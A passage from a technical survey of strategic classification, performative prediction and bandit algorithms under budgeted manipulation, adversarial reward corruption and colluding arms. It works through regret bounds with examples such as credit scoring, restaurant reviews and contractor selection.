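where c is the cost of the change. The outcome that the principal wants to predict stays the same, so every change is gaming. The principal looks for the rule that makes the fewest errors after people have responded.

Suppose applicants repay their loans if and only if their true credit score is at least 600, and everybody can inflate their score by up to 50 points. A cut-off of 600 admits everyone with a true score of 550 or more. A lender that sets the cut-off at 650 makes no mistakes, because exactly the people who would repay can reach it. But applicants with true scores between 600 and 649 have to inflate their scores to get a loan they deserve.

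A lender that does not know the right rule has to learn it from people who have already responded to the current one. The natural measure of its performance is strategic regret, which compares its results with those of the best fixed rule, allowing for how people would have responded to that rule. Much of the literature calls this Stackelberg regret, after a game in which one player commits to a strategy first. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), standard bandit methods for convex functions keep this regret sublinear if the lender's loss, after people respond, is a convex function of the rule.

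Other methods fail when people respond to the rule. The Halving algorithm, for instance, starts with a finite class H of rules, one of which is always right. It follows the majority of the rules that have made no mistakes so far, so each error normally eliminates at least half of them. With strategic applicants, it can make infinitely many mistakes. Suppose each rule in H accepts a different certificate, and a qualified applicant could obtain any of them. Most rules reject any given certificate, so the principal rejects everyone, and the applicant does not obtain one. Rejecting this applicant is a mistake, but it eliminates no rules, because if the principal had used any one of them, the applicant would have obtained the certificate that rule accepts.

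The survey describes an algorithm that avoids this problem and makes at most on the order of Δ ln|H| mistakes, where Δ is the largest number of alternative sets of features one person can switch to. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (2024) improves this to the best possible bound for each combination of rules and feasible changes, provided that some rule is always right and the principal does not randomise. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) studies principals that do randomise, and uses knowledge of the feasible changes to learn more from each round than a bandit algorithm would.

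### Gaming and improvement

Some changes that raise a score also improve the outcome. A borrower who pays off old debts, for example, may become more likely to repay a new loan. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish gaming from improvement by the causal effect of people's responses. The improvement that a rule f brings about is

I(f) = E[outcome after people respond to f] − E[outcome before]

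A rule encourages improvement if I(f) is positive, and gaming otherwise. Suppose a software company favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. The rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better engineers, but it encourages gaming if the two are correlated only because good engineers tend to contribute more, since extra contributions would then leave their skill unchanged. Both explanations can fit the same historical data equally well.

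Rewarding people for an effect of the outcome, and not only for its causes, can lead them to improve the outcome itself. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (Yan, Gupta and Lipton, 2023) gives the example of PhD admissions, where reading the literature raises research ability, which earns better recommendation letters. In the paper's simplest model, a student divides a budget between working on the cause and working directly on the effect, with quadratic costs. If a unit of ability adds one unit to the quality of the letters, students put equal effort into reading and into courting referees when the university rewards only letters. Their research ability then rises about 71% as much as it would if they spent the whole budget on reading.

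Rewarding improvement requires knowledge of causes. To prove this, Miller, Milli and Hardt imagine a procedure that takes any set of data and any costs of changing features, and returns a rule that encourages improvement or reports that none exists. To find out whether variable A causes variable B or the reverse, they treat B as the outcome and set the costs so that people can change only A. If A causes B, some rule encourages improvement, so the procedure returns one. If B causes A, changing A cannot affect B, so the procedure reports that no such rule exists. Running the procedure once for each linked pair of variables reveals the direction of every causal link, which generally cannot be determined from observational data alone.

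The proof assumes that if A causes B, some change to A raises B on average. This holds in a broad class of models, but it fails if, for instance, B equals A times independent noise with a mean of zero, because then no change to A affects B's average. As the paper points out, the theorem shows that finding good incentives takes experiments or causal assumptions, not that good incentives are impossible. The theorem also concerns a procedure that works for all possible costs. A principal dealing with a single population has an easier task, since it only needs to know whether the changes these people would make are beneficial.

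Improvement and accurate prediction can also conflict. Horowitz and Rosenfeld point out that any change in outcomes, even a favourable one, can make an existing rule less accurate. Yan and colleagues find no trade-off between the two goals in the simple models most earlier papers studied, where every feature directly causes the outcome. A trade-off can arise when some features are effects of the outcome.

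### What people's responses reveal

A scoring rule is a kind of experiment, because it leads people to change some features and not others. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) considers a university whose records show that both school grades and the make of the parents' car predict success. If the university rewards expensive cars, families will rent them for the visit day. Cars then predict success less well, and the university gives them less weight when it next updates its formula. If it rewards grades and students study harder, their later success confirms that grades matter.

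In the paper's model, the outcome is a weighted sum of d features plus noise, and features that do not matter have a weight of zero. Each person spends a limited budget on the one feature that raises their score most per unit of budget. The principal periodically re-estimates the weights by least squares, using everyone's changed features and outcomes. Without these changes, the true weights may be impossible to recover. For example, if two features are always equal, putting all the weight on one fits the data as well as putting it all on the other. Once people change one of the features and not the other, only the true weights fit.

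The principal learns only about features that people change. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + 2x₂, both features start at zero, and each person can add one unit to one of them. If the first rule gives more weight to x₁, everyone invests in x₁ and achieves an outcome of 1. The data then contain no information about the effect of x₂, so a principal that prefers small weights when the data don't determine them sets the weight on x₂ to zero. Everyone keeps investing in x₁. The rule predicts outcomes perfectly, but everyone would achieve an outcome of 2 by investing in x₂ instead.

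Bechavod and colleagues solve this by choosing, among the rules that fit equally well, one that gives a large weight to a feature people have not yet changed. If the principal updates the rule about d times over T people, the error in the weights falls to order d√(d log d / T). While the principal is still learning the weights, the method may encourage some people to invest in features that turn out to be useless. It also assumes that the principal observes everyone's outcome and that people really change their features, because the principal can't learn the value of mastering the material from the results of applicants who cheat in an exam.

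Yan and colleagues allow features to affect one another. A principal can discover the direction of every causal link among n features by rewarding one feature at a time. This takes n rounds for one class of costs and at most n(n − 1)/2 rounds for a broader class. They assume that the principal knows which variables are directly linked, that no hidden factor affects several of them, and that the people it scores understand the causal structure and respond accordingly.

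### When the principal sees outcomes only for people it accepts

A lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this problem apple tasting, because a taster learns whether an apple is good only by biting into it. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) combines it with gaming. Each applicant has d features and can shift them by a total distance of at most δ to gain acceptance. Accepting an applicant yields a payoff that is linear in the original features, plus noise, while rejection yields a known constant.

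They compare the principal with the best rule for applicants who do not change their features at all. This benchmark is at least as demanding as that of strategic regret, so their bounds hold for strategic regret too. (The paper itself uses "strategic regret" for the comparison with truthful applicants.)

Their main algorithm accepts the first d applicants and initially estimates how each feature affects the payoff. It then raises the cut-off just enough that nobody below the original one can get in by gaming, as in the credit-score example. It learns only from people strictly above the new cut-off. Someone who had to change their features would have stopped exactly at the cut-off, so those above it must be showing their original features. Ordinary least squares on all accepted applicants would not converge to the right weights if a constant share of them had gamed.

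If applicants arrive at random from a sufficiently varied population, regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. But the constant multiplying √T grows exponentially with the number of features, because few applicants provide reliable data. Suppose applicants are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, δ is 0.5 and rejection yields zero. With 20 features, the learner can be certain that an applicant is showing their original features for only about 1% of applicants, and with 50 features for about one in 10,000. No sequence of linear rules can raise that share.

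When there are many features and few applicants, it is better to accept everyone at first, so that nobody has a reason to game, and then commit to a rule. Accepting T₀ people adds regret of order T₀, and the resulting estimate has an error of about 1/√T₀ in every later round. Total regret is lowest when T₀ is about T^(2/3), and is then of order d·T^(2/3).

Learning is much harder when an adversary chooses the sequence of applicants. Harris and colleagues' algorithm for this case has regret of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)). With ten features (d = 10) and a million applicants (T = 1,000,000), that is about 316,000 before constants, compared with 1,000 for √T. The algorithm's computing time per round also grows exponentially with d.

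All these results assume that every change is gaming and that the principal knows δ, although overestimating δ does limited damage. They also apply only when there are two possible decisions. Earlier work implies that with three or more, no algorithm can match the truthful benchmark in general, though sublinear strategic regret may still be possible.

### Retraining can settle on a rule that is not the best

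Organisations often regularly refit their rule to recent data as behaviour changes. Suppose the lender in the credit-score example starts with a cut-off of 600 and has equally many applicants at every true score. All those with true scores from 550 to 599 inflate them to 600. Most applicants at 600 now default, so a cut-off of 601 fits the data better. The same thing happens at 601 and at each later cut-off until the lender reaches 625. Applicants showing a score of 625 then have true scores from 575 to 625, and slightly more than half of them repay. No other cut-off does better on these data, so the lender stops, although it still lends to everyone with a true score from 575 to 599. A cut-off of 650 would avoid all these errors, but the lender has no data on how people would respond to it.

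*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) generalises this situation to any predictive rule that affects the data it is later used on. A rule is performatively stable if it is the best rule for the data it produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when every rule is judged on the data that rule would produce. In strategic classification, the optimal rule is the benchmark for strategic regret. Stable and optimal rules can differ even when nobody manipulates anything. For example, a navigation app can slow down the fastest road by sending all its users along it.

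Retraining converges to a stable rule if people respond weakly enough to changes in the rule. Let ε be the most the data can shift per unit of change in the rule, γ the minimum curvature of the loss as the rule varies, and β the sensitivity of the loss's slope to the data. Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence for smooth losses when ε is below γ/β. They also show that every stable rule lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal rule, where L is the sensitivity of the loss itself to the data.

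If L is large, that distance can cover the whole range of possible rules. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which retraining leads to the worst rule of all. In one version, the rule is a number θ between −1 and 1, every data point equals 0.75θ, and the loss of a rule θ on a data point z is θ²/2 − θz. The best rule for data at z is θ = z, so each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75. Starting from θ = 1, the loss after deployment goes from −0.25 to −0.14 and then −0.08, and approaches its maximum of zero. Each new rule has a lower loss than its predecessor on the data the principal has just collected, but its loss after deployment is higher than its predecessor's was. With a wider range of rules, the gap between the stable rule and the best one can be arbitrarily large.

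To find the best rule, the principal has to anticipate how people will respond. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic prove that the loss after deployment is a convex function of the rule if ε is below γ/(2β), half the threshold for retraining, and the data respond to intermediate rules in a suitably regular way. Methods that try out nearby rules can then find the minimum, though slowly. If the rule's only effect on the data is a linear shift, it is faster to deploy varied rules, estimate the shift, and optimise against the estimate.

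Even then, it is hard to confirm that a rule is optimal. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a principal can check whether a rule is stable using only the data that rule produces, but to check whether it is optimal, the principal must compare it with every other rule, each evaluated on the data it would produce.

An optimal rule can also be a bad one if the loss it minimises is a poor measure of what we want. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, predicting an outcome makes it more likely. When the parameters for the underlying pattern and the strength of this effect are both 0.2, the stable rule gives the likelier outcome a probability of 75%, which matches the true probability. The optimal rule gives it 83%, although the true probability is then only 77%. The optimal rule still has a lower average squared error, 0.183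 compared with 0.188, because its exaggerated prediction makes the outcome less uncertain.

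## Manipulation limited by a budget

Discounts and free dishes cost money, so a restaurant can afford only a limited amount of manipulation. Feng and colleagues build this limit into their model of the review site. Each arm i has a total budget Bᵢ for all T rounds. Whenever the site picks the arm, the arm may add any amount α, positive or negative, to the reward the site observes, as long as the absolute values of its changes sum to at most Bᵢ. Each arm knows only its own history and aims to be picked as often as possible. Regret is calculated from the true payoffs rather than the observed rewards.

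### Why UCB withstands inflated ratings

In the version of UCB that Feng and colleagues analyse, the margin added to each arm's observed average is 3σ√(ln T / nᵢ). The constant σ describes how widely rewards vary and is at most 0.5 for rewards between 0 and 1. Whatever strategies the arms use, true regret is at most

Σ [max{3Bᵢ, 81σ² ln T / Δᵢ} + 3Δᵢ + 1]

where the sum runs over all arms except the best one, and Δᵢ is the gap between arm i's true average and the best arm's.

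The proof counts how often the site can pick an inferior arm. After n picks, manipulation has raised the arm's average by at most Bᵢ/n, which is no more than a third of the gap once n reaches 3Bᵢ/Δᵢ. The arm's margin falls to a third of the gap once n reaches 81σ² ln T / Δᵢ². After both thresholds, manipulation and margin add up to at most two-thirds of the gap. The site then picks the arm again only if the arm's true rewards have been unusually good or the best arm's unusually bad, each of which has probability at most T^(−4.5) for given numbers of picks. The bound contains the larger of the two thresholds rather than their sum because each pick of the arm both narrows the margin and dilutes the manipulation.

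If a restaurant's quality is 0.1 below the best, there are a million rounds, and σ = 0.5, the second term in the maximum is about 2,800. The bound therefore stays the same until the restaurant's budget passes about 930, after which each extra unit of budget adds 3 to the bound. A budget of 10,000 gives a bound of about 30,000, compared with the 100,000 the site would lose by recommending this restaurant every time.

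Actual regret may begin to rise well before the bound does. As a rough estimate, a restaurant that has added B in total looks as good as the best one until it has been picked B/Δ times, when B/n falls to Δ. The site loses Δ of true payoff on each of those picks, so it loses about one unit for each unit of manipulation.

Two other common rules have similar guarantees. The ε-greedy rule picks a random arm with a probability that shrinks as 1/t and otherwise picks the arm with the highest observed average. Its regret is at most 3Bᵢ per inferior arm plus a term of order ln T / Δᵢ. Thompson sampling draws a value for each arm from a normal distribution centered on the arm's observed average, then picks the arm with the highest value. Each arm's distribution narrows as the rule picks that arm more often. Its regret bound has 6Bᵢ in place of 3Bᵢ. In simulations with three arms with average rewards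 of 5, 8 and 10, the regret of all three rules grew roughly in proportion to the total budget, and Thompson sampling did best.

*Combinatorial Bandits under Strategic Manipulations* (2021) extends the model to a principal that picks a set of arms in each round, and finds that regret again grows linearly with the largest budget. It also proves that an inferior arm with no information about its rivals needs a budget that grows faster than ln T to be picked more than order ln T times.

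### Spending the whole budget at the first pick

Under UCB, a restaurant's best plan is to spend its whole budget the first time the site picks it, because an amount added then counts in every later average, whereas a later addition doesn't affect the averages before it. One reason to wait, however, is that other restaurants have wide margins early on and perhaps unspent budgets, so a restaurant that quickly collects many picks shrinks its own margin when competition is strongest.

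Feng and colleagues show that the advantage of spending the whole budget at once always outweighs the drawback. They compare two runs of UCB in which each arm's nth true reward is the same in both. In one run arm i spends everything at once, and in the other it follows a different plan. The other arms react only to their own histories, so the site picks them in the same order in both runs, apart from the rounds that go to arm i. Whenever arm i has been picked equally often in both runs by the same round, every rival has the same score in both, and arm i's score is at least as high in the early-spending run. If the site picks arm i next in the other run, it also does so in the early-spending run, so spending everything at once never leaves arm i with fewer picks.

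Spending the budget at once is therefore a dominant strategy. If the site caps ratings at five stars, the equivalent strategy is to raise every rating to five stars until the money runs out.

This result also settles whether a site can expect less damage from rational restaurants than from the worst imaginable ones. When every arm spends its budget at the first pick, true regret is at least

Δ_min Σ Bᵢ/(2Δᵢ) − a term of order ln T / Δ_min

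where Δ_min is the smallest gap. With a single inferior restaurant, this is half its budget minus a logarithmic term. For the restaurant with a budget of 10,000, the constants in the proof put the site's regret at no less than about 3,750. The upper bound therefore has the right order even in equilibrium. For ε-greedy and Thompson sampling, the same spending plan causes regret of the same order, but nobody has shown that it is the arms' best plan.

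### Nobody may lower the best arm's proxy

The result depends on the assumption that the best arm's rewards reach the site either unaltered or inflated. Feng and colleagues set the best arm's budget to zero because it would use a budget only to attract more picks, which helps the site. In the simulations, giving the best arm a budget hardly changed regret. The guarantee holds if a single adversary controls all the other arms, and it extends to users who rate too generously because the site paid them to try something.

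Attacks on rivals violate the assumption. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* gives the example of click fraud, in which bots repeatedly trigger an advertisement without clicking on it, making it look unpopular so that a competitor's ad replaces it. Restaurants can similarly harm their rivals by posting fake bad reviews.

Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, worked out how little such an attacker has to change the rewards in total if it sees each pick before altering the reward. The attacker wants the principal to favour a target arm. Whenever the principal picks a different arm, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that arm's average below the target's by a chosen margin plus an allowance for chance. It does not need to know any arm's true average. The total reduction is of order ln T against both UCB and ε-greedy.

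Their theorem can be applied to two restaurants with a gap of 0.1, σ = 0.5 and a million rounds, assuming ratings can fall as low as the attack requires. If the attacker keeps the better restaurant's average at least 0.5 below the other's, then with 95% probability UCB picks the better restaurant at most 126 times, and the attacker changes ratings by less than 200 in total. True regret is then almost 100,000. If a restaurant could change only its own ratings, by the same total of 200, the regret bound of Feng and colleagues would be about 2,800.

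Lowering a rival's rewards soon makes further attacks unnecessary, as described earlier, but an arm that raises its own rewards has to keep doing so. The more often the principal picks the arm, the more rewards it has to inflate to keep its average up, so staying in first place for most of T rounds requires a total manipulation budget proportional to T.

*Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) presents another attack on UCB and proves that the budget it needs is within factors of order log log T of the smallest possible. The paper suggests that UCB may be the easiest of the common rules to exploit because it does not randomise.

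### Algorithms built for altered rewards

If rivals can lower the best arm's rewards, the principal needs a different algorithm. Much of the research assumes an adversary that may alter any arm's reward but must do so before it knows which arm the principal will pick. The budget C is again the sum of the largest change in each round.

A principal can use randomness against such an adversary. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* starts from a simple algorithm that picks all arms in turn and permanently drops any that is clearly worse than another. An adversary can get the best arm dropped by altering only the first few rewards, a number of order ln T. To prevent this, the principal runs several copies of the algorithm in parallel and chooses at random which one to consult, with some chosen only rarely. A copy consulted with probability p receives on average only a share p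 of the alterations, so the most rarely consulted copies receive almost clean data. These copies learn slowly, but their decisions can override those of the faster ones.

The regret of this method is roughly KC times what it would be without alterations. With BARBAR, the algorithm in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, alterations add to the regret instead of multiplying it. BARBAR divides time into phases of increasing length and bases each phase only on data from the one before, so old alterations lose their influence. It also picks every arm at least a few times in each phase, so an arm that looks bad can recover.

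BARBAR's regret still includes a term KC, because the adversary can use its budget in one phase to lengthen the next, which leads to more picks of bad arms. BARBAT, the algorithm in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025), removes the factor K by fixing the length of each phase in advance and giving all spare picks to the arm that looked best in the previous phase.

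The best bound in their comparison is slightly lower and belongs to Tsallis-INF, which Zimmert and Seldin published in 2021. It takes more computation because it solves a small optimisation problem in every round to set the probability of picking each arm. Its true regret is of order C + Σ ln T / Δᵢ. No algorithm can avoid the term C in general, because an adversary can erase a gap of Δ for C/Δ rounds, during which the principal can only guess.

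Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, explains how the guarantee depends on whether regret is measured in altered or true rewards. The regret of Tsallis-INF in altered rewards is of order X + √(CX), where X = Σ ln T / Δᵢ, so it grows only with the square root of C. True regret differs from this by at most 2C, as before. Since √(CX) is at most (C + X)/2, this gives the bound of order C + X.

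*Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) contrasts these guarantees with research on attacks and points out that they do not cover an adversary that acts after seeing the pick. Such an adversary uses none of its budget on arms that the principal does not pick, so randomising no longer weakens its manipulation. Wang and colleagues study this harder case. A principal that knows C can widen every arm's margin by C/n, which keeps the true average inside the margin whatever the attacker does. Regret is then of order KC + Σ ln T / Δᵢ. No algorithm can improve on the KC term, because the attacker can hide the best arm for about C picks, and a principal that does not know which arm is hidden has to pick every arm about C times.

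If the principal does not know C, the algorithm has regret of order √(KT) + KC², up to logarithmic factors. With ten arms and a million rounds, this bound becomes vacuous at a budget of about 316, even before counting constant factors. Part of the loss is unavoidable. As noted earlier, a budget of the order of an algorithm's regret without attacks is enough to make its regret linear, so a very small budget can mislead an algorithm that learns very fast from clean data. In particular, no algorithm can have regret of order C^a plus a power of ln T, for any fixed a.

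The table compares true regret in each case, leaving out constants. The last row also leaves out logarithmic factors. B is the total budget of the inferior arms.

| Who can alter what | Algorithm | Order of true regret |
|---|---|---|
| Inferior arms alter their own rewards after the pick | UCB | B + Σ ln T / Δᵢ |
| An adversary alters any reward before the pick | BARBAR | KC + Σ ln² T / Δᵢ |
| Same | BARBAT | C + Σ ln² T / Δᵢ |
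| Same | Tsallis-INF | C + Σ ln T / Δᵢ |
| An adversary alters any reward after the pick, C known | Elimination with wider margins | KC + Σ ln T / Δᵢ |
| Same, C unknown | Elimination in phases | KC² + √(KT) |

The restaurants in Feng and colleagues' model also act after the algorithm picks an arm, so the last two rows are the closest comparison. Plain UCB does better than either without knowing anyone's budget, because nobody can lower the best arm's ratings. A site that can reliably detect false bad reviews may therefore gain more by removing them than by replacing its algorithm.

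### An agent that distorts its own actions

Budgets also matter when a principal deals with one agent and tries to infer what that agent knows. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, study a leader, here the principal, and a follower, the agent, who meet in T rounds. Their model resembles a job of size ζ that the two share. The agent knows ζ, its private type, and the principal does not. If the principal does u and the agent does v, their costs are

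principal: (ζ − u − v)² + 2u² + βv²

agent: (ζ − u − v)² + v²

The principal and the agent both dislike leaving work undone, and each has a cost of effort. Both know β, the weight the principal gives to the agent's effort.

When β = 1, a principal that knew ζ would contribute ζ/5, and the agent's best response would be to contribute 2ζ/5, which is the amount the principal wants. A principal that has only an estimate z contributes z/5. If the agent then responds optimally, its cost is (ζ − z/5)²/2, which is zero if z = 5ζ. The agent therefore wants the principal to estimate its type at five times the true value, because the principal would then contribute ζ and the agent would not have to contribute anything. In general, the agent's preferred estimate is β(3β + 2)ζ / (β² + 2β − 2), or 3ζ when β = 1.5.

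The principal bases its estimate on noisy observations of the agent's actions, so the agent can raise the estimate by working harder than its best response. With β = 1, a deviation of m lowers the agent's payoff by 2m² in that round. The budget C_T caps the expected total of these losses, and hence of the squared deviations. The principal announces its learning rule in advance, and the agent plans its deviations accordingly.

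Güçlü and colleagues prove that, for the best learning rule and the worst type, the principal's regret is of order

max{log T, min{C_T, T}}

Regret here is the principal's cost beyond what it would incur if it knew ζ and the agent did not manipulate. In each round, regret is roughly proportional to the squared error of the estimate plus the squared deviation. The logarithm comes from noise alone, because the squared error after t observations is about 1/t, and these errors add up to about log T over T rounds.

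The term C_T comes from an argument about imitation. Suppose the principal could learn every type accurately, and let β = 1. An agent of type 1 can behave exactly like an honest agent of type 1.1 by adding 0.05 to its best response in every round. The principal then sees the same data from both agents and settles on 1.1. The deviation lowers the type-1 agent's utility by 0.005 per round, but the higher estimate raises it by about 0.016, so the agent gains by imitating. A principal that can distinguish the two types when both behave honestly therefore gives the type-1 agent an incentive to behave dishonestly.

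The budget determines how far apart the two types can be. Imitating a type at distance δ for T rounds uses an amount of order Tδ², so a budget of C_T allows a distance of about √(C_T/T). The agent gains an amount of order Tδ, which exceeds the amount it uses when δ is small. The principal cannot have low regret for both types, and an error of size δ in every round adds up to regret of about Tδ², or about C_T. When C_T grows in proportion to T, regret is linear in T, as it can be with a patient agent that has no budget limit.

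A simple learning rule achieves the best possible rate without knowing C_T. The principal corrects each observation for the effect of its own estimate, averages all corrected observations so far, and keeps the result within the range of possible types. Deviations then increase the total squared error by at most a constant times the sum of their squares.

A cap on the sum of squared deviations still allows many small deviations. Deviations of 0.01 in each of a million rounds add up to 10,000, but their squares sum to only 100. They do little harm because the principal's loss is also quadratic in the error. By contrast, a site that picks the wrong restaurant loses the full gap between that restaurant and the right one, even if only a small manipulation changed its choice.

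The lower bound applies to every learning rule, but only when the form of the principal's contribution is fixed in advance. The theorem does not rule out that a principal could make exaggeration less attractive by also changing how its contribution depends on the agent's action.

Güçlü and colleagues also give an example in which some manipulation helps the principal. The principal's learning rule uses only the latest observation and omits a scaling factor, so with β = 1.5 its estimate averages only 46% of the true type. The agent wants an estimate of 3ζ and pushes it upwards, towards the truth. With a budget of 0.0003 per round, the average estimate rises to about 48%, and the principal's long-run regret per round falls from 0.1461 to 0.1457. With a budget of 0.01, regret rises to 0.1546 because distorted actions also harm the principal directly. When β = 2, that harm outweighs the benefit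 even at the smallest budgets. The improvement is tiny even in the favourable case, and the principal could remove the bias without manipulation by restoring the scaling factor.

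## Agents who hold back part of the reward

In the game that Braverman and colleagues study, a principal can observe its true payoff exactly, have very low regret and still earn almost nothing. Suppose a company pays a fixed fee for each repair job and picks one of several contractors to do it. The contractor can do good work or save on time and materials, and the company sees only the result. In the model, the arm the principal picks receives a private reward v, hands over an amount x and keeps v − x. The other arms get nothing in that round. Each arm tries to keep as much as possible over all T rounds, whereas the restaurants in the previous section spent a budget to attract as many picks as possible.

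The principal observes its payoff x, so the proxy has no error. The problem is the benchmark, because regret compares the principal's income with what the best fixed arm offered, and the arms choose their offers.

### Competing or sharing the market

Suppose one arm's reward is always 1 and the other's is always 0.8. The principal uses a low-regret rule such as Exp3. If the arms compete, the better one hands over slightly more than 0.8 and the principal soon picks it almost every time. If both hand over almost nothing, the principal has no reason to prefer either, and each arm can be picked in about half the rounds. The table gives average payoffs per round.

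| | Arm worth 1 | Arm worth 0.8 | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arms compete | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The arms share the market | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

Sharing wastes 0.1 per round because the weaker arm is pulled half the time, but both arms are better off. The principal's regret stays low because neither arm offers the principal more.

Every algorithm with low regret against worst-case rewards can face an approximate equilibrium of this kind, by the theorem of Braverman and colleagues described earlier. The principal's total income is then only o(T), meaning that it grows more slowly than T. Other equilibria can be much better for the principal. In the example, competing is also an approximate equilibrium. Let δ be the most regret the algorithm can have. If the weaker arm always hands over its full 0.8, the principal earns at least 0.8T − δ, which leaves the better arm at most 0.2T + δ whatever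 it does. If the better arm always hands over 0.8, the weaker arm can keep at most δ. A low-regret guarantee doesn't determine which equilibrium the arms will play, but both arms prefer the one that is worst for the principal.

### How the arms keep to the split

Each arm wants more than its share of the rounds, so the arms need a way to enforce the split. *Strategic Arms with Side Communication Prevail Over Low-Regret MAB Algorithms* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2024) gives a strategy for K arms that builds on the one in the original paper. Each arm knows the principal's algorithm and calculates the probability p that the principal will pick it next. It then offers θ(1 − p), where θ is a small amount that shrinks towards zero as T grows, so an arm offers less when the principal is more likely to pick it.

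Because the principal has low regret, it then picks the two arms about equally often. Its expected income in a round is 2θp(1 − p), which is at most θ/2. Always picking the first arm would have earned θ(1 − p) in each round. If regret is at most δ, the sum of 1 − p over all rounds can therefore exceed T/2 by at most δ/θ. This means the first arm gets at least T/2 − δ/θ picks on average, and so does the second. An algorithm with high regret might stick with one arm regardless of the offers.

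Ben Yahmed and colleagues set θ = √(Kδ/T), which limits the principal's total income to order √(KTδ). An arm's gain from deviating is at most of the same order. If δ is about √T, both bounds are of order T^(3/4).

The strategy also threatens any arm that takes too many rounds, because an arm that falls more than B = 7√(KTδ) picks behind an equal share hands over its whole reward from then on. If the arm worth 1 took too many rounds, the weaker arm would start offering 0.8, and the better arm could keep only about 0.2 per round instead of 0.5. If the weaker arm took too many, the better arm would offer 1, which the weaker arm can't match.

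This strategy works only if the best arm earns at least as much from sharing as from winning a competition. With K arms, this requires μ₁ − μ₂ ≤ μ₁/K, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the best and second-best arms. The second-best arm's mean must therefore be at least half of the best arm's when there are two arms, and at least 90% of it when there are ten. If there are many arms and one is clearly the best, this strategy won't work, though others might.

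With two arms and δ = √(T ln T), B is larger than an equal share until T passes about two million, so in shorter games no arm can fall far enough behind to carry out the threat. This is also true in the paper's simulation, which has ten arms and 500,000 rounds, so the simulation can test whether the offers even out the picks but not whether the threat deters cheating.

### Regret that allows for reactions

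Ordinary regret compares the learner's reward with what the best fixed arm would have earned from the same offers. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that this comparison loses much of its meaning when the opponent reacts to the learner, because different picks would have led to different offers. An algorithm could even achieve low regret by provoking its opponent into making every alternative look equally bad. They propose policy regret, a form of strategic regret that accounts for how the opponent would have reacted if the learner had chosen a single arm throughout. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) calls it the natural benchmark for strategic opponents that adapt.

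No algorithm can keep policy regret sublinear against every opponent. For example, an opponent can set all later losses based only on the principal's first pick. If that pick is the arm the algorithm was most likely to start with, the principal loses 1 in every later round. Otherwise, it loses nothing in any round. With two arms, the expected loss is about T/2 or more, while always choosing the other arm would have led to no loss. Ordinary regret is zero because both arms have the same loss in every round after the first.

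Arora and colleagues describe another opponent, closely resembling the colluding arms, that computes Exp3's probabilities and sets each arm's loss equal to the probability that Exp3 picks it. Exp3 ends up choosing all arms equally often and its loss grows linearly in T, while playing any single arm throughout would have led to sublinear loss.

Guarantees are possible if the opponent's reaction depends only on the last m rounds. The principal can then pick the same arm for a whole batch of rounds, so that the opponent's response settles, and treat the batch's average as one observation. This gives policy regret of order T^(2/3) for bandits. The guarantee does not cover colluding arms that count all past picks and permanently punish a large shortfall, because their reactions depend on more than the last m rounds. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also proves that against some opponents,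 any sequence of choices with sublinear policy regret has linear external regret, and vice versa.

Even policy regret sets too low a standard when arms can hold back rewards. An arm that knows it will always be chosen has no reason to pass on any reward, so always choosing one arm may earn the principal nothing. A more useful benchmark is the income the principal could get with well-designed rules.

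### A price set by the second-best arm

Braverman and colleagues design a mechanism that earns the principal the second-highest mean in nearly every round. It works like a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The principal announces the rules in advance, and each arm knows its own mean.

1. The principal picks each arm once. The amount w that an arm hands over serves as its claim about its mean.
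2. The arm with the highest claim wins, and the second-highest claim becomes the price.
3. The principal picks the winner for almost all remaining rounds and demands exactly the price each time. If the winner ever fails to pay, the principal stops picking it. If the winner always pays, it gets one bonus round in which it can keep everything.
4. At the end, each arm gets free rounds in which it can also keep everything. Their average number is u + ln w, where u is a constant large enough for the lowest mean an arm might have.

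The free rounds act as a scoring rule, a reward scheme under which honesty gives the best expected result. An arm with mean μ that claims w gives up w in the first round and receives free rounds worth μ(u + ln w). If it raises its claim by a small amount dw, it loses another dw and gains μ dw/w, so its best claim is w = μ.

Reporting its true mean is a dominant strategy for each arm in the auction, because overstating the mean could only win the arm rounds at a price above its mean, and understating it could only lose profitable ones. In the example, the arm worth 1 wins at a price of 0.8 and keeps 0.2 per round. Without the bonus round, it could keep the whole reward in the last paid round without penalty. The bonus round deters this, because the arm would save 0.8 but lose a bonus worth 1.

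Exclusion, which can also deter arms from exaggerating their clicks, is easy to apply here because the principal knows the price and sees every payment. The principal doesn't need to know what the winner received to threaten exclusion.

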